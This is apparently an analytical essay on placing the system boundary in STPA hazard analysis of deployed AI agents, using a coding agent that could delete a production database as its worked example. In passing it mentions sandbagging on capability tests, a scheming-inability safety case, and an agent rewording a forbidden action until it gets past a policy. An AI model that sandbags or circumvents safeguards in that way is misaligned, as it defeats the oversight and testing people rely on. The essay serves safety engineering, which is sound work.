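# Where to draw the system boundary in hazard analysis of deployed AI agents

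## What a system boundary is and how engineers place one

Before an accident happens, engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for conditions that could cause harm and for the causes of those conditions. They use it on aircraft, cars, and chemical and nuclear plants. Researchers have recently begun to use it on AI agents, which are systems in which a language model can edit files, run commands or operate other software as well as produce text.

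Every hazard analysis needs a system boundary, which separates what the analyst examines and may redesign from what the analyst treats as surroundings. For an AI agent, the boundary has at least three plausible positions. It can enclose only the trained model. A wider boundary adds the software that turns the model's output into actions, along with the tools and passwords that software holds. A still wider one adds the people who give the agent work, the colleagues who check the results and the companies whose machines the agent reaches. Each choice produces a different list of hazards. Analysts choose partly on technical grounds and partly by considering who has the power to fix the hazards they find.

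### Loss, hazard and environment

Most of the vocabulary comes from Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA look for hazards in how controllers direct a process and in the feedback those controllers receive.

A loss is an outcome that those with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft, leaked information, a failed mission or a ruined reputation. A system is a set of components that act together towards a common goal. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. The environment is everything outside the system boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it.

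The handbook's example is a nuclear power plant. People in a city die only if the plant releases radioactive material, the city is nearby, and the wind blows toward it. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind, and they may have no say over where the city stands. So the release is the hazard, the wind and the city belong to the environment, and the deaths are the loss. A release is still a hazard when the wind blows out to sea, because the definition requires only that it would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.

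This definition excludes many things that people ordinarily call hazards. Bad weather is not a hazard for an aircraft in this sense, but the aircraft suffering harm from the weather is. Engineers can design against that harm by planning a route around the storm or building an airframe that withstands it. "Brake failure" is excluded because it is one possible cause of a hazard, such as failing to slow down after landing. "Aircraft in flight" is excluded because nobody would build an aircraft to keep it out of that state, even though flight can end in a crash. Likewise, an agent with permission to change a company's code could do damage with it, but the company bought the agent to make such changes. The analyst has to find the more specific state that the company never wants to be in.

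Losses can lie outside the system boundary, but hazards must be inside it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI, treating losses as real-world outcomes and hazards as states inside the system.

### The four steps of STPA, and where the boundary comes in

An STPA analysis has four steps. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a worked example in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), shows what each step contributes.

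Analysts begin by defining the purpose of the analysis. They name the losses, decide what the system is and where its boundary lies, and list the hazards, ideally no more than seven to ten. They then restate each hazard as a constraint. For a spacecraft, the loss might be a failed mission, the hazard landing too fast, and the constraint a maximum landing speed.

Next they draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. A controller can be a computer, a pilot or a manager, and each one acts on a process model, its stored picture of the thing it controls. On the lander, a computer could command the descent engines to shut off, and sensors in the footpads provided feedback about touchdown.

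The third step is a search for unsafe control actions. A command can cause a hazard in four ways:

- the controller gives it when it should not;
- the controller withholds it when the situation calls for it;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

Each entry for an unsafe control action has to state the context, because engineers would never have designed in a command that was always unsafe. For example, switching off the lander's engines is correct on the ground but unsafe while it is in the air.

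Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command or why a sound command might not take effect. The lander's legs unfolded during descent, as planned. The footpad sensors picked up the resulting vibration, which was within the design specification, and sent a momentary signal to the computer. The computer's process model changed to "landed", and the computer shut down the engines, as specified. No part had broken, but according to Leveson and Thomas the craft was still 40 metres up. Thomas adds that the original safety assessment relied on methods that search for failed parts, and that it missed the lack of a software requirement against cutting the engines without an active landing indication.

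In Thomas's outline of the method, the analyst defines the losses, hazards, boundary and environment in the first step, so every later step depends on where the boundary is. Suppose an analyst had drawn it around only the lander's computer, which did what its specification required when it received a touchdown signal. The legs would have been part of the environment. A careful analyst might still have asked what happens when a touchdown signal is false, but would have had no model of the legs to show that unfolding them could produce one. With the boundary around the whole lander, the analyst can identify the vibration as a cause and consider more fixes. Thomas suggests a mechanical interlock that prevents engine cut-off before physical landing, which an analyst could not propose if the hardware were outside the boundary.

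The boundary therefore restricts the hazards, causes and fixes that the analysis can cover. Each hazard must be a state that the system's designers can do something about. The boundary restricts causes less strictly, since STPA scenarios can include environmental conditions as disturbances or bad inputs. In the handbook's analysis of aircraft brakes, for example, a wet runway makes the wheels slide, but the analysis doesn't explain why the runway was wet and still open, because that concerns the airport. Fixes must be inside the boundary because, as Leveson writes, system engineering "cannot change things outside the system boundary".

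Analysts can go back and move the boundary. STPA is iterative, and according to the handbook, analysts should expect later steps to reveal hazards that earlier ones missed. In practice, moving the boundary gets harder with time. *Systems engineering*, a free Open University course, illustrates this with a product called Autodesk Workcenter. Its designers drew the boundary around what would fit in the product's box, so they thought of the product as software and left out the consultancy that customers needed to get it working. Redrawing such a boundary is easy in the first weeks, when it exists only on paper, but harder once the team has designed the product and spent money based on it.

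### The rule of control

Analysts need a rule for placing a system's boundary because nothing in the physical world settles where a system ends. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction and give the example of an airport. An airline sees it as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper sees it as shops and customers. *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, by Adcock, Wells and colleagues, likewise treats the boundary as ultimately the observer's choice.

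The handbook's rule is to draw the boundary around the parts that the system's designers have some control over. Safety engineering aims to remove hazards or reduce their effects, so a finding is most useful when it reaches someone who can act on it.

Two companies can follow this rule for the same AI agent and draw different system boundaries, because "the designers" could mean either the company that trains the model or the company that uses the agent. The company that trains the model controls the training data, the training process and the resulting weights, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. It has little control over which passwords a customer gives the model, or whether anyone reads the output. The company that uses the agent decides what the agent may access and who checks its work, but cannot retrain the model.

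*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of RobotCorp, a fictional company that builds robots that work alongside people and wants to use an AI agent to write product code. RobotCorp's boundary includes Google's Gemini 2.5 model as configured, the software around it, its permissions, the monitoring of generated code, changes that make the robots more tolerant of bad code, and general IT security controls. The boundary excludes the base model as supplied, the internet, the regulatory setting, the company's corporate functions and the person who decides whether to deploy. RobotCorp vouches for its own configured copy but takes the underlying model as given. If it moved to a newer version of Gemini, it would have to validate the system again before the agent regained its right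 to merge code.

RobotCorp's boundary excludes the company's own corporate functions, though the company surely has some control over them. The rule of control limits what is worth including, but analysts also leave out things within that limit to keep the work manageable. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew their boundary at the edge of an AI developer's organisation. They excluded losses to society at large to keep the analysis manageable, and accepted that other analysts would plausibly identify other hazards.

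The boundary also depends on what counts as "some control". Leveson and Thomas understand control broadly, to include procedures, incentives, culture and regulation as well as hardware. A customer that cannot retrain a model can still refuse an update or switch suppliers. The handbook leaves the analyst to decide whether that amounts to some control over the model.

Anything outside the boundary still matters if the safety conclusion depends on it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and Barrett and colleagues describe RobotCorp's environment as the things its safety case relies on but does not assure. They had hoped to build on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the same model. One obstacle was that Google DeepMind had argued that the model was safe under its own internal oversight, which customers don't get with the model.

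Engineers can remedy this with a boundary assumption, a written claim about something outside the boundary on which the safety conclusion depends. The handbook gives an example from the coast of Washington state, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The rental company had no control over ferries, so the rule of control reasonably places them in the environment. But the device depended on the assumption that only a thief moves a car with its engine off. If someone had written that assumption down, a colleague in a region full of islands would have had a fair chance of objecting to it.

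### Sorting by role, and defining the item first

Systems engineers have a second way to separate what is inside from what is outside, which starts from the system of interest rather than from control. The international standard for system life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, defines this as the system whose life cycle is under consideration, as quoted in *System-of-Interest (glossary)* from SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers. The Open University course describes two other groups of systems around it. Enabling systems contribute at some stage of its life without taking direct part in its operation, as a factory does for a car. Systems in the operating environment exchange goods, energy or information with it while it runs. The current edition of the standard keeps this distinction and has a clause on "interfacing, enabling, and interoperating systems" (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023).

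Sorting an agent's related systems this way brings out the enabling systems, which the rule of control can hide. The computers and data that trained the model are an enabling system, and so are the tests that the developer ran before release. An analyst who draws only the parts present when the agent runs will leave these off the diagram, although a flaw in either could affect everything the agent does. A database that the agent queries, by contrast, is a system in the operating environment. According to the course, a project may also have to take responsibility for creating an enabling system, so the label "enabling" is not a reason to ignore a system.

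The car industry adds a rule about timing. ISO 26262 is its standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part on the concept phase, lists the work in order: item definition, then hazard analysis and risk assessment, then the functional safety concept. An item is a system, or a combination of systems, that carries out a function of the vehicle. The sister standard on vehicle cybersecurity opens its threat analysis in the same way. itemis' *Item Definition*, a software vendor's glossary entry, explains that engineers there must describe the item's functions, its preliminary architecture and its boundary, the last by way of its interfaces to other items in the vehicle and to systems outside. They also record the assumptions on which the analysis relies. The document does not stay fixed. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International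 expects the hazard analysis to reveal much that the first item definition missed. (ISO 26262 also provides for a part that a supplier develops before its eventual vehicle is known, on stated assumptions about its use.)

The item definition mostly offers an AI developer discipline, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows the confusion that results without it. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the surrounding software, long-term memory, tool access and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees.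 Without knowing both, a reader cannot tell which system the argument covers, however good the tests behind it are.

ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned. An agent can delete the wrong files with every component in working order, so an analyst who borrows the standard's item definition for an agent should still cover nominal performance.

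### The parts of an agent, and an example

To say precisely where a line runs through an agent, one needs names for the parts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, supply a compact notation. They write a configured agent as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model. H is the harness, also called scaffolding: the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and control flow. Zhu and Cai include in it retry logic, the handling of identity and credentials, and the user interface through which a person can approve an action or take over. E is the operational environment, meaning whatever the agent observes and changes, with the rules about which actions are possible and what follows from them. U is the user or institution that delegates authority to the agent. Zhu and Cai deliberately keep other affected people out of U, since those people may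 bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

Zhu and Cai's E differs from "environment" in hazard analysis, which means whatever lies outside the boundary, so its contents change when the boundary moves. E is a fixed part of the agent's world, and a wide enough boundary will contain it.

The comparisons that follow all use one example. A software company lets a coding agent edit the repository that holds its source code and run commands on its machines. A model developer trained the model, and a harness vendor wrote the software that connects the model to files and commands. A hosting firm runs the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on, and keeps its backups. A programmer at the software company sets the agent's tasks, and a colleague reviews code changes before they go live. Some commands can reach the hosting firm's systems if they carry a valid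 credential.

An analyst can draw the system boundary at three places in this arrangement. The model boundary contains only the trained weights and their behaviour. The agent boundary contains the model, harness, tools, credentials and permissions. The deployment boundary also contains the users, reviewers, organisations, procedures and infrastructure around the agent.

| Part of the example | Letter | Who controls it | Model boundary | Agent boundary | Deployment boundary |
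|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | M | Model developer | inside | inside | inside |
| Prompts, memory, tools, control flow | H | Harness vendor; software company through its settings | outside | inside | inside |
| Credentials and permissions | H and E | Software company issues them; hosting firm decides what they unlock | outside | inside | inside |
| Repository and company machines | E | Software company | outside | outside | inside |
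| Production database and backups | E | Hosting firm; software company in part | outside | outside | inside |
| Programmer who sets the task | U | Software company | outside | outside | inside |
| Reviewer and review procedure | none | Software company | outside | outside | inside |
| The company's customers | none | none of the four firms | outside | outside | outside |

Credentials fall under two letters because the harness stores and presents them, but what they permit depends on rules at the hosting firm. An analyst using the agent boundary therefore has to know something about a machine outside that boundary, and will usually have to record it as a boundary assumption.

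Suppose the losses are that customers' data is permanently deleted and that the service stops. These losses are the same at every boundary, because losses may fall on people outside it, but the hazards differ. At the model boundary, an analyst can write that the model outputs a command to destroy data unrelated to its task. At the agent boundary, the hazard might be that the agent holds a credential that can delete production data while it works on a task that doesn't need that access. The deployment boundary lets the analyst write that a single command can reach every copy of the production data. Any of these states could precede the loss of the same database, and a different firm would have to act on each.

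The rule of control fits the narrower boundaries better than the deployment boundary, which is the widest, because no single firm controls everything inside it. The model developer can change the weights, and the harness vendor can rewrite the harness and choose which models to support. The software company controls the most, through its settings, procedures and contracts, but it cannot change the weights or the rules by which the hosting firm's systems accept a deletion. An analyst who reads "some control" strictly will therefore choose a narrower boundary, while one who counts contracts, purchasing and the choice of supplier as control can justify the deployment boundary.

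## The case for analysing the model alone

The rule of control favours drawing the boundary around the model, because the model's developer can act on whatever an analyst finds there. If tests show that a model tends to run destructive commands, the developer can retrain the model or decline to release it.

Much of the safety work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is analysis of the model alone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls this work "upstream" and the established safety engineering of systems such as vehicles and clinical systems "downstream". Upstream analysts treat risk as an aspect of what a model can do and generally assess it without reference to any context of use. Downstream analysts start from one application and look for hazards in it.

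### Why start from the weights

A developer cannot know everywhere its model will run. It may let anyone download the weights, as DeepSeek does. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), DeepSeek and OpenAI announced models of comparable ability in software work in early 2025, but OpenAI kept its weights private. Thieves may also steal private weights. Even a customer who only reaches the model over the internet can put it in a harness the developer never sees. An analyst who studies one agent learns about that agent, but the same weights may be running in thousands of others.

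Only some safeguards are copied along with a model's weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on placing hard limits on what models can do, sorts such limits by whether developers apply them in the training data, in the weights, or in software that filters the inputs, outputs and actions of the running system. A thief who copies the weights gets a model that still has the limits applied in the data or the weights, but not the filters, and can try to undo the remaining limits with further training. *Position* recommends combining all three kinds because each has its own weaknesses.

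A flaw in the weights also reaches every product that uses them. ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), a submission to a consultation on general-purpose AI, describes these systems as "singular points of failure" for countless applications. Suppose a model tends to mistake an unfamiliar database for a test copy. The software company might discover this through an accident and add a rule to its own harness, but every other customer's product would still have the flaw.

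The same flaw can defeat a safeguard. If the software company used a second AI agent to review the first one's code, and both ran on the same model, the reviewer might miss the same mistakes that the coder makes. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* raises this problem for two adaptations of one model, and predicts that even separately developed models will share limitations if they learned from the same data. A diagram of the deployment would show the coder and the reviewer as separate components, but someone has to examine the models to learn how independent the two agents are.

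### The upper-bound argument

To draw conclusions about harnesses it will never see, a developer usually tests the model in conditions more favourable to harm than any real deployment would offer. If the model cannot do the dangerous thing in those conditions, it should not be able to do it in a real deployment.

The analyst first names a capability that a loss would require, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, and sets a threshold above which it becomes dangerous. Testers then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, which they call elicitation. They write strong prompts, supply good tools, allow many attempts and may train the model further on the task. The analyst takes the best result as a ceiling. In symbols, let c(M, x) be the capability that model M shows in set-up x, let T be the set-ups that the testers tried, and let D be all the deployments that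 could occur. The claim is that

max c(M, t) over all t in T ≥ c(M, d) for every d in D

If the left-hand side is below the threshold, so is every deployment. The analyst doesn't have to describe the deployments, only to be confident that none of them elicits more capability from the model than the testers did.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, is the source of what researchers call the inability argument: the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, which six outside reviewers found hard to pin down, is an argument of this kind. The bound holds only under several conditions:

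- The testers are at least as good at elicitation as any future deployer, and have at least as much time and money. An inability argument therefore needs evidence about the testers as well as the model.
- The model performs as well as it can during the test. If it underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, the measured ceiling is too low.
- The loss requires the capability that the testers measured. If there is an easier route to the same loss, a low score on the harder one says little.
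- The rest of the deployment does not supply the missing ability. A weak model could still complete a dangerous system if other models or specialised attack tools do most of the work.
- The bound lasts as long as people use the weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model when someone invents a much better harness, but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

These conditions are demanding, and the last is hardest to meet when a developer releases a model's weights, which is also the case that best motivates drawing the boundary at the model. The developer then has to bound what people will do with tools that don't exist yet. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* doubts how strong an inability argument can be while nobody fully understands how the models work. *Safety Cases* rates its example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give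 and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three. Experimenters can also directly measure whether results from a bare model carry over to agents.

The argument works less well for tendencies than for capabilities. Better elicitation brings test results closer to a model's maximum capability, but a tendency is a rate that depends on the situation. A model might delete something without being asked in one session out of 10,000 when its instructions are clear, and far more often when a disk is full and the user has told it to hurry. Testers can report the rates for the situations they tried, but they have no general reason to think those were the worst ones.

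Even for the situations tested, it takes many trials to establish that a failure rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. A claim of one in a million needs about three million such trials. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* mentions a target that downstream engineers might set of at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours. It contrasts this with evaluations in which attempts to talk models out of their safety training succeed tens of per cent of the time. Whether that success rate is tolerable depends on how the model is used, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

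### Whether safety is a property of the model

The dispute over this boundary goes back to an exchange in the spring of 2024. In March, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil and now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model alone, because safety depends so much on where and how people use the model.

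Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email is never given. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor make similar points about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions are ordinary questions about bioengineering, and about disinformation, where a propagandist can put accurate news summaries into a misleading context. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses in the case of phishing.

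In May, Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. He thought they had made several important points and some incorrect ones. He wrote that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment. In his view, finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude one or the other don't help.

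The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they mean different things by "model property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether someone can judge safety without knowing the context, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can improve safety. One can answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing so when they say that aligning models or red teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses) is not useless. They wanted red teams to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, such as whether AI could automate a whole cyberattack. This is close to the question that the upper-bound argument is meant to answer.

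On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong wherever harmless and harmful uses call for the same output and the attacker can hide the difference. But it does not show that refusing both uses always sacrifices too much. Their essay first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. They withdrew the exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented, but added that many developers refuse to generate any nudity and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. So a blanket limit in the model can be sensible even when the model lacks context, if people lose little by it. How often that is true has to be judged separately for each capability, which is roughly O'Keefe's position.

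Open weights also complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative, which is for whoever hosts a model to monitor how people use it, since a malicious account is easier to spot from hundreds of queries than from one. An attacker who runs downloaded weights on their own computer has no outside host to monitor them, so the only remaining defences are those the developer built into the weights and those protecting the target.

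Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse. They said that their argument applied "less strongly" to many other failures, including accidents, but didn't analyse these in full. One reason it applies less strongly to accidents is that nobody is hiding the context. The programmer in the example wants to keep the production database and would gladly tell the model which one it is. If developers train the model to check before it deletes anything, the training helps in every harness that lets it check. O'Keefe's argument is therefore stronger for accidents than for misuse. The limit that Narayanan and Kapoor identified still applies, however, because a model can check only what its harness lets it see.

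### A precedent from the car industry

Engineers who accept that safety is a property of whole systems still analyse parts separately. For example, a chip maker has to design a chip before knowing which cars will contain it. ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context", a part that its maker develops for no particular vehicle function. The standard's guidelines include a clause on the idea, with use cases (ISO, 2012).

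Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe how a part is developed out of context in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The standard's hazard analysis normally starts with the vehicle system, called the item, but the maker of an out-of-context part has no item to analyse. The maker instead writes down assumptions about the safety requirements that a vehicle would place on the part and about the design around it, then develops the part as the standard demands. When a manufacturer puts the part into a real vehicle, someone has to establish that the assumptions are true there. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

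Šljivo and colleagues write these promises as contracts, each a pair ⟨A, G⟩. If the surroundings satisfy the assumptions A, the part guarantees the behaviour G. A "strong" contract must hold in every intended use of the part, while a "weak" one covers behaviour that appears only in some systems. They tried the method on software that a manufacturer could reuse in two construction machines to move the lifting arm to a set position. For a coding model, a contract might assume that the harness labels every production system and guarantee that the model asks before deleting anything with that label.

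The precedent supports the model boundary, but only as part of a larger analysis. ISO 26262 attaches hazard analysis to items, and a part developed out of context can never be an item. The part's maker works from assumed hazards, and the analysis is incomplete until an integrator checks them. That check is hard even in the car industry, which has long practice at dividing up work. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes the difficulties of applying the scheme when a car maker, its direct supplier and a chip maker each do part of the work. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends checking whether the manufacturer has considered every relevant aspect of how people will use the system, and whether the supplier has considered how its component will fit into that system.

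Integrators may also need to look beyond the supplier's list, because a supplier cannot list side effects that arise from equipment it doesn't know about. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), when a new element is added to a European railway, the firms responsible must ensure that it works, that it fits with the elements around it, and that introducing it has no unacceptable side effects on the safety of the resulting system.

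The precedent fits general-purpose models even less well. The maker of the lifting-arm software can assume that its customers have a lifting arm. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, define a general-purpose model as one that its developer creates without explicitly considering the final system. The developer therefore has no short list of uses from which to derive assumptions. Habli and colleagues still call model-level work significant and essential. They treat the safety argument for a general-purpose model as one module of a larger safety case, alongside a module for the system in which the model is deployed.

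In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) consider the problem from the side of engineers who integrate general-purpose AI into safety-critical systems. They observe that it is already used in such systems, from clinical chat assistants to software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it makes them. Yet its development is so complex that it can exceed the "context-specific bounds" of established assurance methods. They review what the existing literature on general-purpose AI safety offers these engineers, restate the open problems, and set out upstream and downstream considerations for firms that integrate closed-source systems. An integrator under ISO 26262 is supposed to verify the supplier's assumptions, which is difficult when the component is closed-source and the integrator cannot inspect it.

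Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that developers' safety cases for frontier AI usually argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but they base their argument for an aircraft's safety on the decisions they made throughout its design. For AI, the equivalent evidence would include what the developer removed from the training data and why it chose one architecture over another. A boundary that contains only the weights and their behaviour excludes the training process, so an analyst who accepts this criticism has to look outside that boundary even to make a good argument about the model.

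### The model boundary applied to the coding agent

The hazard at this boundary is a command to destroy data unrelated to the task. The analysis has to rest on the model's tendencies rather than on inability, because any model that can maintain software knows how to delete files and drop database tables. To measure those tendencies, the developer can build a simulated company, with a fake repository and database, and give the model tasks that might lead it to issue a destructive command. For example, resetting the database might clear an error, a disk might be nearly full, or the user might ask the model to "clean up" without saying what. The testers vary the prompts and tools, run each task many times, and count the sessions in which the model destroys something it had no reason to touch.

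Such tests might show that the model is more likely to delete data after several failed attempts, or that it assumes without evidence that a database is a test copy. The developer can retrain the model in response to either finding and so help every customer who takes the new version, which no customer could do alone.

The tests cannot identify a hazard involving credentials or backups, because neither is a state of the model. Like the phishing email, a deletion command is the same text whether or not it does harm. It is routine on a scratch copy, but it destroys the customers' data if it targets the production database, the agent holds a valid credential, and no backup survives. The model-level analyst can only record these conditions as boundary assumptions for other firms to check.

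| Condition | Place in a model-level analysis | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs a deletion that its task does not need | Hazard | Model developer |
| The model mistakes the production database for a test copy | Cause of the hazard | Model developer |
| The harness shows the model which database is live | Boundary assumption | Harness vendor, software company |
| The agent holds no credential that can delete production data | Boundary assumption | Software company, hosting firm |
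| A backup survives any command the agent can send | Boundary assumption | Hosting firm |

A defender of the model boundary could try to avoid the assumptions by supposing the worst case, in which every credential works and no backup is safe. Safety then depends on how rarely the model issues a destructive command. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 practice sessions without a failure. If real sessions resemble the practice ones, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, but with 10,000 real sessions a day, that still allows up to ten destructive commands a day. The developer could lower the rate by training the model to refuse all deletions, but programmers often delete files and tables, and they would need a different tool for that.

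## The case for analysing the model with its harness, tools and permissions

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a database by itself. The deletion happens when a harness passes that text to a tool, the tool runs it as a command, and the database accepts the credential sent with it. These conditions can hold however capable the model is. Zhu and Cai observe that a company can give a weak model broad credentials, and that a model that reasons well may have no authority to act. Analysts who draw the boundary around the agent therefore treat the model with its harness, tools and permissions as the smallest system that can have an accident.

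Most agents also run in a loop. The harness sends the model the result of each command and prompts it for the next one until the task is finished. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) attributes agentic behaviour to this loop rather than to any single output of the model. One command can destroy a database even without a loop, but the loop gives the agent many more chances to send that command. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that at first rejects a forbidden action, then rewords it several times until one version gets past the policy.

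The claim about the smallest system applies only to agents. A chatbot's text can hurt someone who follows bad advice, but it is the person who acts. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), the safety problem becomes "operational rather than purely linguistic" once the software itself acts.

This boundary also has a practical advantage under the rule of control. The software company in the example can withdraw a credential or switch off a tool within hours. To change a tendency of the model, the developer has to retrain it, and customers then have to adopt the new version.

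### Drawing the agent as a control structure

STPA's second step is to draw the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues drew one for a coding agent inside an AI company, showing the agent as a single controller below a software engineer and a safety team. An analyst who draws the system boundary around the agent can show the model, harness, tools and permissions within that controller separately.

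The analyst begins with the controlled process, which here is the repository, the company's machines and the production database. These lie outside the boundary but appear on the diagram because the agent acts on them.

In STPA terms, the model is the controller. A controller has a process model, which is its picture of the system it controls, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses commands. Nobody can identify the two as separate parts inside a language model. The model's picture of the database depends on its weights and on its context, the text that the harness supplies at each step. If the context describes the production database as a test copy, that picture is likely to be wrong, even if the weights are excellent.

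The tools are the actuators, which carry out the controller's commands. *Sema Code* (2026), a design for coding agents, sorts their operations into file edits, shell commands, skills and calls to external services. An agent can usually undo file edits within a session, but shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system, can have permanent effects. Skills are internal capabilities that change how the agent behaves, and calls to external services reach other firms' systems. The example agent could delete the production database through a shell command or an external service, so the analyst has to list both routes.

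Tool results, such as error messages and file contents, are the feedback. They pass through the harness, which may shorten them or leave some out.

Permissions are the constraints on what the agent can do. The harness can block a command, and the hosting firm's systems can reject it. A rule in the prompt does not constrain the agent in this way, because it is only more text for the model to take into account. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken. The prompt contained a rule against this, but no software enforced it.

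Finally, the harness needs its own box as a second controller, because it determines when to ask the programmer for approval and when to end the loop. Analysing it can reveal hazards that replacing the model would not fix. For example, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output, a gate that controls report exports, and an engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

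### Four unsafe commands and their causes

Two hazards are enough to show the next step for the coding agent. The first, given earlier for this boundary, is that the agent holds a deletion credential its task doesn't need. Carlucci and colleagues begin their list of hazards with a general form of this one, an AI system with more permissions than its task requires. The second is that the agent is changing production data in a way it cannot undo. Each of the four types of unsafe control action can lead to the second hazard.

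| Type | Unsafe control action | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The agent deletes a production table when its task concerns only the test copy | The harness shortened a tool's output and cut the line that named the database |
| Withheld when needed | The agent does not save a copy of a production table before overwriting its contents | The harness offers no tool for saving copies |
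| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes an old table before the system has finished copying it to a new one | The copy command reports success as soon as copying starts |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent lets a clean-up job run on after it has removed the expired records, and the job starts on current ones | The harness returns no feedback until the job ends |

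To look for causes more systematically, Carlucci and colleagues use four questions from Thomas's version of STPA. Applied to the deleted production table, they lead to different firms:

- The feedback was correct and the model still sent the wrong command. For example, the output named the production database and the model ignored it. The model developer can train against this.
- The feedback was wrong, late or missing, as when the harness cut the database's name. The harness vendor can fix this.
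- The model sent a sound command but something went wrong on the way. The harness might split a long command in two and run the first half without the condition that limited it to test records. This is also a matter for the harness vendor.
- The command arrived intact and the process responded unexpectedly. The test copy might share storage with the production database, so that deleting one damages the other. Only the hosting firm, or the software company that set up the copy, can rule this out.

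The cause lies in the model only in the first case, and a model-level analyst would have no diagram of the harness from which to identify the others. An agent-level analyst can investigate the first three cases but has to record an assumption about the last.

Carlucci and colleagues also use the hazard of excess permissions to derive three constraints, one for each stage of an accident. None of these constraints requires the model to behave well. The first is that the agent should have only the permissions its current task needs. For the coding agent, this might mean a credential that expires when the task ends. If the agent has more permissions than it needs, the system should detect and revoke them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already done harm with them, the system should undo the changes, including any new accounts or credentials the agent created.

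### What analysts have found

The analysis that fits the agent boundary most closely is in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a calendar assistant with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. In the scenario, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, but reveals the reason in its message. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. The harm comes from combining a tool that reads private details with one that sends messages.

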